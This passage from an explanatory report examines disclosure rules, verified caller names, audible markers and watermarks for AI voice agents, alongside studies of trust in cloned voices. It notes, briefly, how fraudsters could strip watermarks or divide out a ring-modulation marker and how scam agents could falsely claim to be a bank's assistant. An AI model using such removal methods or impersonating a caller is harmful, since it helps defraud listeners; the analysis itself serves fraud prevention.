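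The public could comment until October 2024. The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal since. In March 2026 it asked about a different kind of disclosure in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 26-52* (2026), namely whether companies should have to tell customers when a foreign call centre is handling their call.

American law already regulates calls with artificial voices, and the FCC has decided that cloned voices count as artificial. *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI Generated Calls* summarises the main duties: callers generally need consent, must identify who is responsible for the call, and in some cases must let people opt out. They do not have to say that the caller is an AI. In its 2024 proposal, the FCC asked whether saying so would add anything useful, given that callers must already identify who is responsible.

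Some states have their own disclosure laws. California's B.O.T. Act, passed in 2018, covered bots that communicate online and mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it may not apply to phone calls. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) describes the act more broadly, as requiring companies to disclose automated customer-service agents at the outset, with fines of up to $2,500 per interaction.

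### Verifying who is calling

From a spoken disclosure, listeners learn that they are hearing a machine, but not whether it is who it claims to be. The Commission's guidelines also require AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. But a fraudster's agent can claim to act for a bank just as easily as the bank's own agent can. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, but it does not require this.

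American phone companies already use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check whether a caller's number is genuine. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) notes that this can help people spot a faked number but doesn't tell them who is calling. The FCC therefore proposed requiring phone companies to show a verified name whenever they show that a call has the highest level of number verification, according to *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls*. At that level, the caller's own phone company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number.

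The table compares what the two measures would tell someone about five callers if both worked as intended.

| Caller | Says "I am an AI" | Verified name |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's AI agent | Yes | The bank |
| Bank employee | No | The bank |
| Fraudster's AI agent posing as the bank | Only if it helps the fraud | Someone else, or none |
| Human fraudster posing as the bank | No | Someone else, or none |
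| Clone of the customer's daughter | No | Someone else, or none |

People can use the verified name to tell the two honest callers from the three impostors, however good the voice is. The disclosure helps them tell the bank's AI agent from its human staff, who are equally honest.

Caller names can also mislead people. A fraudster could register a company under a name much like the bank's, and a daughter who has lost her phone may really be calling from a stranger's. The proposal also would not put a name on every call. Cloud Communications' *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* explains that the proposal does not generally require names to be shown, and that the technology for sending them works only on internet-based phone networks. If many honest calls still arrive without a name, people can't treat a missing name as a warning.

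The FCC adopted the proposal for consultation in October 2025 and took comments until early February 2026, according to Covington's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025). It was still a proposal when the FCC cited it in the March 2026 notice, and no final rule seems to have followed. For now, calling back on a known number is the more dependable check.

### Disclosure and trust in a cloned voice

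In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested whether disclosure makes people trust a synthetic voice less. They used a game in which, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, each participant had $1.25 and could keep it or hand it to a partner. If she handed it over, the partner could either take $3.50 and leave her nothing, or roll a die. If the partner rolled, the partner got $2.50 whatever the number, and the participant got $3.50 unless the roll was a 1, in which case she got nothing.

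A roll was worth about $2.92 to her on average (5/6 × $3.50). Someone who cared only about average winnings should hand over the money if she thought the chance of the partner rolling was above about 43% (1.25/2.92). Her choice measures trust because she stood to lose real money if the partner was selfish.

Participants first phoned a free number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers a recording to clone. Before deciding whether to hand over the money, they heard a message from their partner urging them to do so. Half heard it in a clone of their own voice and half in another voice. The researchers told half of each group that the partner was another player and the other half that it was an AI agent.

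People trusted a partner significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. The researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI reduced this increase in trust. The clone seems to have worked partly by making participants feel that the partner was similar to them. The effect was stronger when the audio was clearer, so newer cloning software might produce a larger effect.

The 2022 conference paper reports figures from an earlier version with 1,118 participants, some of whom got a written message or no message at all. About 75% handed over the money, whether or not the researchers had disclosed the use of AI. Among those who heard a clone of their own voice with the AI disclosed, 89.5% handed it over. With groups of this size, disclosure is unlikely to have lowered trust by more than about five percentage points overall. But only 115 people heard the clone with disclosure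 and 112 without, so for clones alone the experiment could have missed a drop of several points.

Participants may also have learned little from the disclosure. Schanke and colleagues made the voices from ordinary phone recordings using older software, and they acknowledge that the voices were rough enough for people to recognise as a machine's without being told. Disclosure might matter more with a voice that would otherwise pass for human. In his Jotwell review, Eyal Zamir adds that the researchers disclosed the AI but not that it was copying the participant's voice, and that disclosing the copying might have made a difference.

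People reacted very differently in a field experiment cited by Schanke and colleagues. Luo and colleagues had an AI agent phone customers of a Chinese loan company and offer to renew their loans. Disclosing that the caller was an AI cut the number of renewals by 79.7%. The customers were making a real decision and apparently had not realised that the caller was a machine.

This suggests that disclosure can make people much more reluctant to do what a caller asks, which gives honest companies a strong commercial reason not to disclose unless the law makes them. But refusing a loan from an AI agent is different from detecting an impostor. The company was genuine, so some of those who refused may have turned down an offer they would have liked from a person.

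### Why similar voices persuade

A fraudster has little reason to imitate a listener's own voice on the phone, but the result matters more widely if any voice that resembles the listener's is more persuasive, as other research suggests. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes work by Kimberly Hyun, who studies marketing there. She measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, and compared the voices of people pitching on the television show *Shark Tank* with those of the investors. She also analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and ran four experiments with advertisements. Similar voices were more persuasive in all of these studies.

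The television and crowdfunding results could have other causes, since people with similar voices are often similar in sex, age or background. The advertisement experiments, which found more trust in similar voices, are better evidence that the voice itself matters. The university's account does not mention any test of disclosure.

Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, also found that people liked and trusted voices more when they were similar to their own. The study found no such benefit for average voices, whereas Hyun found that Kickstarter campaigns raised more when the speaker's voice was close to the average of the target audience. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff measured ratings, while Hyun measured money raised by campaigns that differed in much besides the speaker's voice.

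Companies could use such similarity to make an assistant more persuasive while truthfully disclosing that it is an AI. This would not be impersonation, since the assistant would not pretend to be anyone else. But it could still influence listeners who correctly judge that the voice is synthetic and belongs to the company it claims to represent.

### What labels change

In Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues' *The label effect in speech perception*, 200 people listened to short passages from novels, some read by humans and some by ElevenLabs clones. The researchers labelled each recording "human" or "AI-generated", sometimes falsely. Listeners rated recordings more positively when they were labelled "human", whether the voice was human or AI. They rated AI voices labelled "human" above human voices labelled "AI-generated".

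Kipp and colleagues measured how positively people rated the voices, which is closer to liking than to trust, and did not test detection. The recordings were of a novel, so the listeners heard no request for money. Still, the result shows how much a false statement about a voice's origin can change how people hear it, and a fraudster could make one. Labels changed older listeners' ratings less, so a disclosure might also do less to put them on guard, though liking a recording less is not the same as becoming wary. Previous experience with AI voices had no effect on the ratings.

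Erscoi and Kinnunen tested the opposite kind of label, one that vouches for a recording. They asked 47 listeners to detect synthetic speech and showed the words "This originates from a verified source" with a random half of the recordings, whether genuine or fake. The label had no overall effect on detection or on ratings of sound quality. The researchers did not measure trust.

Listeners marked about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point fewer to 7 points more. They also spent about half a minute less on each labelled recording. Some may have relaxed when they saw the label, even though their accuracy hardly changed. The instructions to look for fakes had already made everyone suspicious, which the researchers think probably weakened the label's influence. A verified name on an unexpected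 call might reassure people more.

People can also believe a label without acting on it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about four policy proposals, and 94.6% of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it. The labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them, how accurate they thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made a text seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults but had few wider effects. Both studies used written messages, and the labels didn't suggest that anyone was lying.

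Disclosure may have affected the loan calls and the policy messages differently because of what was at stake. Someone deciding whether to borrow money needs to trust the caller, while a reader can judge an argument without caring who wrote it. A phone request for money is more like the loan calls, so it would be premature to conclude from the text experiments that people will ignore AI callers' disclosures.

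### Honest disclosure and silent fraudsters

The obvious objection to disclosure rules is that fraudsters will ignore them. A fine for failing to disclose an AI agent will not deter someone who is already committing fraud, and a scam that uses a cloned voice to impersonate a victim's daughter would fail if the caller disclosed it. The rules therefore mostly affect callers who do not intend to defraud anyone.

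Supporters can reply that if every legitimate AI agent discloses that it is AI, people will learn to suspect an artificial voice that doesn't. This would restore some of the value that an artificial voice had as a warning sign in the invented town before honest firms added 140 artificial-sounding AI agents. Suppose the law now requires those agents to disclose that they are AI, but not the clinic's old reminder system, which uses no AI.

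| Invented situation | Chance of a scam if an artificial voice does not disclose | Chance of a scam if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 6% (10 of 160) | – |
| All 140 agents disclose | 50% (10 of 20) | 0% (0 of 140) |
| Only 126 of the 140 disclose | 29% (10 of 34) | 0% (0 of 126) |
| All 140 disclose, and so do half the scammers | 33% (5 of 15) | 3% (5 of 145) |

If all legitimate companies follow the disclosure rule, an undisclosed artificial voice is as strong a warning of fraud as it was before they adopted AI. But much of this benefit disappears if even one in ten honest agents breaks the rule, so enforcement against legitimate companies would matter even though they aren't committing the fraud.

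Fraudsters can also disclose that their caller is an AI, as in the last row, and doing so could make their false claims about identity more believable. An impostor's agent could say "I'm your bank's AI assistant" because customers have learned that the bank's calls begin this way. One of Bhatti and colleagues' participants already took a supposedly artificial voice in a simulated scam as a sign that the bank had made it.

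The benefit is also limited to calls that sound artificial. A listener can notice that a synthetic caller has failed to disclose only if she can hear that the voice is synthetic, and in recent tests people could barely tell good clones from real voices. If she can't tell, she may take the missing disclosure as a sign that the caller is a person.

Researchers have found a similar mistake with other kinds of content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants saw warnings on some items but not others, and the items without warnings became more credible to them. This *implied truth effect* persisted even when researchers explained how the labelling worked. The warnings concerned disputed content, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect occurs with phone calls.

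The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Saying that an AI had written a profile lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. People seem to judge a label against whatever else they think is around. Disclosure may therefore affect trust most while people expect both human and AI callers, which is also when a missing disclosure is most likely to mislead them.

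The invented town shows how that could happen. Suppose the 140 new agents sound human instead of artificial. Of the 980 natural-sounding calls, 150 (15%) are then synthetic, made up of the 140 honest agents and 10 scams. Once the honest agents disclose that they are synthetic, 840 natural-sounding calls remain without a disclosure, and only the 10 scams, about 1%, are synthetic. A resident who hears no disclosure is therefore right to think that the caller is almost certainly human.

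Someone who hears a natural-sounding caller give no disclosure would be wrong to think the caller is more likely to be honest than before the rule. The chance that a natural-sounding call is a scam was 1.0% before the rule (10 of 980) and is 1.2% among those that still come without a disclosure (10 of 840), because the honest agents now disclose and are no longer in that group.

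## Audible markers and voices that do not sound human

A spoken disclosure doesn't help someone who misses the first few seconds of a call or doesn't speak the caller's language. An audible marker, a sound or distortion that identifies a voice as synthetic without words, could last as long as the voice does. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan proposed one in an early 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They asked companies to pass the speech of every talking AI and robot through a ring modulator, the device that turned an actor's voice into a Dalek's in 1960s *Doctor Who*.

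They argue that people need to know whether a person or an AI is talking, because a person can be a friend, while an AI is at best a tool and at worst a means of manipulation. They think labels can't tell listeners this because speech comes in so many forms. A marker has to work in any language and in a clip only a second long. A ring modulator is simple enough to run in real time, and they say it leaves speech intelligible. Audiences also associate its sound with robots after decades of film and television.

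They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and an amplitude of at least 20%. Their two samples, made from an AI-generated podcast, use 30 Hz at 25% and 40%. An AI wrote the 50-line program that added the effect.

### What the effect does to speech

A ring modulator multiplies the sound wave of a voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying two pure tones produces two new ones, at the difference and the sum of their frequencies:

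cos(A) × cos(B) = ½cos(A − B) + ½cos(A + B)

A 200 Hz component of the voice and a 50 Hz tone therefore give 150 Hz and 250 Hz. A vowel consists of a base pitch and its multiples, say 200, 400 and 600 Hz, which the ear fuses into one voice. The new frequencies (150, 250, 350, 450 and so on) don't belong to that series, so the voice sounds metallic.

A pure ring modulator would remove the original frequencies. The percentages in the essay seem to be modulation depths, which keep the original voice and add a weaker copy on each side of every component:

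marked voice = original voice × [1 + m cos(2πft)]

Here f is the frequency of the tone and m is the depth. At a depth of 25%, each new component has an eighth of the original's amplitude, which makes it about 18 decibels quieter. At 40%, it has a fifth of the amplitude and is about 14 decibels quieter. The listener also hears the loudness flutter f times a second.

Most of the marker should survive a traditional phone line, which carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. The line would remove the 150 and 250 Hz components in the example, but it would carry the copies of a 1,000 Hz component, which fall at 950 and 1,050 Hz. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the energy in a collection of telephone recordings lay between 345 and 3,618 Hz, and the marker would accompany all of it. The effect of heavy compression is harder to predict. Mobile networks typically encode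 speech in slices of about 20 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of a 50 Hz flutter, so the encoding might blur the flutter. Schneier and Raghavan give no measurements from phone calls.

Roughness may make listeners both notice the marker easily and dislike it. In *Rough is salient*, Arnal and Gonçalves (2025) review research on roughness, the harsh quality of a sound whose loudness fluctuates 30 to 150 times a second. Screams, sirens and fire alarms have it, while ordinary speech and singing have very little, so a marker in this range would stand out. Arnal and Gonçalves also suggest that people may not habituate to rough sounds because they are so hard to ignore, which would be an advantage over a sentence repeated at the start of every call.

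But in an experiment, people found trains of clicks most aversive at 40 Hz, which is inside the range that Schneier and Raghavan recommend. *Auditory roughness elicits defense reactions* also links roughness to unpleasantness. Harshness grows with the strength of the fluctuation, and the clicks were not speech, so a 20% setting may bother people much less than these results imply.

The essay cites no listening test of whether people recognise a ring-modulated voice as a machine's or can understand it. The closest evidence is in the comments beneath it. At least three readers thought the samples sounded like a bad connection or an over-compressed recording. One with slightly impaired hearing found the 40% sample almost too garbled to follow, and another found the effect painful through headphones. These readers are few and self-selected, but their reactions are reason to doubt that the effect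 is "universally" robotic. If it resembles a bad connection, people could mistake a real caller with poor reception for an AI.

As an inexpensive first test, researchers could play marked and unmarked voices over real phone lines to people who have never heard of the scheme, including some with hearing loss, and ask them who was speaking and what each voice said.

### Beeps, chimes and watermarks

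China already requires a label on synthetic audio. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a provider can use either a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "A" followed by "I".

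The label can come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. For voice assistants and automated customer service, this means the beginning or end of a round of interaction. If each short sound lasted a tenth of a second, the rhythm would take about a second.

Yu Yonghe, a department head at China's internet regulator, gave two reasons for using a rhythm as a label in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Some recordings are too short for a spoken label, and a rhythm interrupts the listener less. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels on social media, news sites and video platforms, and 60% found the labels helpful in identifying AI content. The survey came from the secretariat of the national committee that issued guidance for the scheme.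 Its figures cover all labels, most of them visual, so they don't measure how many people would recognise the rhythm on a phone call.

A fraudster can avoid an opening rhythm or chime by starting the recording just after it. A periodic beep is harder to avoid, but if it sounds every ten seconds, a two-second excerpt has only about a one in five chance of catching the start of a beep. In the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, the supposed daughter spoke only briefly before a man took over.

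Inaudible watermarks, which European law favours for synthetic audio, are small changes to the sound that software can detect but people can't hear, so they don't annoy listeners. The speech company Cerence AI already offers them in its text-to-speech product. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) assessed the technology for the European Commission in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*. The two systems they examined were close to 100% accurate on clean recordings. A stronger watermark survives more processing but is easier to hear.

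Ordinary handling can destroy a watermark. Serra and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which every available method was vulnerable to replay, where the sound is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. A scammer who holds a phone up to a laptop would do this unintentionally. Passing the speech through a neural codec, which compresses a voice and then regenerates it, can also remove the watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark on certain codecs gave promising resistance to codecs not used in training.

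How reliably a watermark can be detected in a phone call depends on how the audio is compressed. In *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), a detector recognised 98% of watermarked speech at the quality of a standard digital phone line, but only 7% after an internet codec compressed it to 16 kilobits per second. A watermark designed for phone calls can do better. The system in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* places its mark within the telephone band, and it verified all 72 telephone clips under each of eight kinds of processing.

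Watermarks have no common standard, so in the worst case a phone would have to run a separate detector for every company that sells synthetic voices. Serra and colleagues point out that when a detector finds no watermark, the result doesn't show whether someone removed it or the audio never had one.

The ring modulator is easy to remove too. At a depth of 25%, the multiplier in the formula varies between 0.75 and 1.25. Because it never reaches zero, anyone with a clean copy of the audio who knows the frequency and lines up the timing can divide by the multiplier and recover the original voice. A single published frequency would help honest companies sound alike, but it would also help fraudsters strip the marker. The marker should survive the laptop loudspeaker better than a watermark would, because anything a listener can hear in the room will probably reach the phone's microphone.

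| Marker | Who can notice it | How a fraudster removes it | In a two-second excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring modulation | Anyone who hears the effect and knows its meaning | Divides out the modulation | Present whenever the voice speaks |
| Beep every ten seconds | Anyone who can hear the tone | Cuts or filters it out | Present about one time in five |
| Opening chime or rhythm | Anyone listening at the start | Skips the opening | Usually absent |
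| Inaudible watermark | Only software with the right detector | Replays, regenerates or heavily compresses the speech | Depends on the system; some spread one message over several seconds |

A watermark could instead prove that a caller is genuine. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system that does this by hiding a 16-bit message in live speech. At its weakest setting, the receiver read more than 91% of the bits correctly under most kinds of distortion. At 91%, only about 22% of messages would arrive without an error (0.91¹⁶), unless the system also corrects errors. Still, the watermark helps verify who is calling, and fraudsters gain nothing by leaving it out.

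### When some callers leave the marker out

Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to follow their proposal for audible markers, but they argue that this is true of every security standard and that most AI voices will come from major companies anyway. One reader compared the proposal to the "evil bit", an old joke among internet engineers in which hackers label their own malicious traffic.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 calls, 500 come from people, 480 from honest AI agents and 20 from AI scammers. If 95% of the honest agents carry the marker, 456 calls have it and 544 don't. The unmarked calls come from 500 people, 24 honest agents and 20 scammers, so AI accounts for 44 of the 544, or about 8%, compared with 50% of all calls. The marker works well for telling people from machines. But, as with spoken disclosure, scams make up a larger share of the remaining calls, rising from 2% of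 all calls to 3.7% of unmarked ones.

| Invented situation | Unmarked calls | AI share of unmarked | Scam share of unmarked | Scam share of marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 1,000 | 50% | 2.0% | – |
| Half of honest AI calls marked | 760 | 34% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 95% of honest AI calls marked | 544 | 8.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Same, and half of scam calls | 534 | 6.4% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Same, and all scam calls | 524 | 4.6% | 0% | 4.2% |

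The number of scam calls stays at 20, so the marker harms nobody who remains as careful as before. But people may take "unmarked" to mean "safe". Suppose 4 of the 20 scams succeed when everyone is moderately wary of every caller. If people relax with unmarked callers and 6 succeed, the marking scheme has caused two more people to lose money, even though it labelled nearly every legitimate automated call correctly.

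The fourth row shows how a marker could still make unmarked calls safer. If voice suppliers add the marker before the audio leaves their servers, scam calls made with a commercial service carry it by default. The scam share of unmarked calls falls below its original 2% once the marker is on a larger share of scam calls than of honest calls. Here 46.5% of honest calls carry it (456 of 980), so at least 10 of the 20 scam calls would have to carry it too. How likely this is depends on how many scammers use commercial services rather than open models, and on how many strip the marker.

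In the last row, the scammers add the marker themselves, just as they might volunteer a spoken disclosure. The same 50-line program would make a fraudster's agent sound exactly like the bank's. Whoever introduces a marker would therefore have to tell the public that neither its presence nor its absence identifies the caller.

### Friendly without sounding human

Companies could also design a non-human persona, a voice and character that people recognise as a machine's from the start. Whether customers would accept one depends partly on whether they like an assistant for sounding human or for being pleasant. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri come closest to separating the two in *Attractive synthetic voices*. They asked 75 American listeners to rate the voices of four actors and four generic AI voices, without telling them that any were synthetic. Each voice said "Kids are talking by the door"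 in four tones, including cheerful, sad and angry.

Listeners gave the human voices an average of 4.28 for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the synthetic voices 3.45. Their average willingness to interact with the speaker was 4.10 for the human voices and 3.49 for the synthetic ones. Both kinds of voice scored higher when they sounded happy than when they sounded neutral, and lower when they sounded sad or angry, so a cheerful manner seems to help both.

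The synthetic voices dated from December 2022 and were meant to sound human. Listeners later recognised only 55% of them as AI, though they recognised 86% of the human voices as human. The experiment therefore shows that manner matters for a slightly unconvincing imitation of a person, and a deliberately mechanical voice could fare worse. The experiment did not measure trust or comprehension.

Listeners disagreed widely about which voices they liked. Their agreement on attractiveness was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although most people gave similar ratings when they heard the same clip again. A company will probably not find one non-human voice that pleases everybody.

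Bruder and colleagues review earlier studies of openly artificial voices, which had mixed results. Older systems were less popular than human speakers and took more mental effort to understand. American and German listeners found Alexa's standard voice less warm, natural and comforting than a person's. But when researchers made Alexa's delivery more expressive in conversation, the people talking to it did not find it more likeable or engaging, though outside listeners did. This is some evidence that users do not need all the sighs and laughter of humanlike voices.

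A recognisably artificial voice does not necessarily lose listeners' trust. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than human ones, though they later identified most of the AI voices as artificial. This suggests that a bank could use a recognisably artificial voice and still sound honest, but also that a robotic sound may not put people on guard. In Tu and colleagues' simulated scam, a robotic voice still persuaded dozens of university staff to enter digits.

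A voice's persona also affects how well it marks the speaker as a machine. Some of Schneier's readers would prefer a monotonous delivery to a ring modulator. It would be easier to listen to, but call-centre staff who read from scripts can sound monotonous too, and customers already mistake some of them for machines.

A gender-ambiguous voice has the same problem. Many people have voices that strangers can't place as male or female, and a public that took ambiguity for a sign of AI would mistake them for machines. Such a voice might still avoid casting every assistant as a helpful woman, a habit that Nautilus' *How Talking Machines Got Their Voices* (2025) traces back to cockpit warnings. Nobody seems to have tested whether listeners on the phone take a gender-ambiguous voice for a machine's, or whether it makes them more careful.

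Context can also tell listeners that a voice is artificial. In the *Nautilus* article, a firm, soothing alto repeats "Pull up" to a fighter pilot. The voice sounds like a woman's, but any pilot would know that it comes from the aircraft. Similarly, the owner of a smart speaker knows that the device is talking. An unexpected phone call provides no such context, so the case for an audible marker is strongest there.

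### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a ring modulator is that it would make a good product worse. People use voice assistants while cooking or driving, when a voice that is harder to follow is a nuisance, and for someone with hearing loss it may be useless. Adank and Wang found that cloned voices can be easier to understand in noise than human ones, and distortion might remove that advantage. Supporters can reply that the depth of the effect is adjustable, and Schneier and Raghavan expect the industry to test settings before agreeing on one. Companies could also limit the effect to phone calls and leave assistants' voices unmodified on their owners' devices. But if tests showed that older listeners can follow the voice only when the effect is too weak for them to notice, the proposal would fail for many of the people it is meant to protect.

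A marker could also misrepresent people who speak through a computer. Someone who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may phone her bank in a synthetic copy of her old voice. A robotic marker would suggest to the bank that she is a machine, even though she chose every word. The obvious response is to exempt her, as the FCC proposed to do for disclosure requirements, and to mark speech only when an AI generates the words.

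Callers exempt from the marker could be mistaken for scammers. In the 95% example, 20 of the 44 unmarked AI callers are scammers, so a bank clerk who heard an exempt caller's synthetic voice and no marker would have some reason to hang up. A verified caller name would help the exempt caller more than any rule about how she sounds.

Stigma would spread beyond people who use speech devices. Some people whose larynx has been surgically removed speak with an electrolarynx, a vibrating device held against the throat. Its buzz is somewhat like the effect that Schneier and Raghavan propose, so these callers would suffer if the public learned to treat that sound as a machine's. This is a good argument for a chime or the Chinese rhythm, which nobody could confuse with a human voice, although both are weaker markers in short clips.

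Finally, companies have reasons to avoid marking their voices at all. Disclosure sharply cut loan renewals in the Chinese field experiment, and a robotic sound throughout the call would be a far more persistent reminder that the voice is AI. ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* tells advertisers that too much emphasis on AI "may backfire" and suggests softer wording that doesn't trigger listeners' bias. Under a voluntary scheme, the first company to adopt the marker would sound worse than its competitors.

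A legal requirement would remove most of that disadvantage, since every company would have to sound equally robotic. An audible marker is also easier to enforce than a watermark, because a customer who finds out that an unmarked caller was an AI can complain without any special software. But this depends on customers finding out, so the companies with the most convincing voices would be the least likely to be caught.
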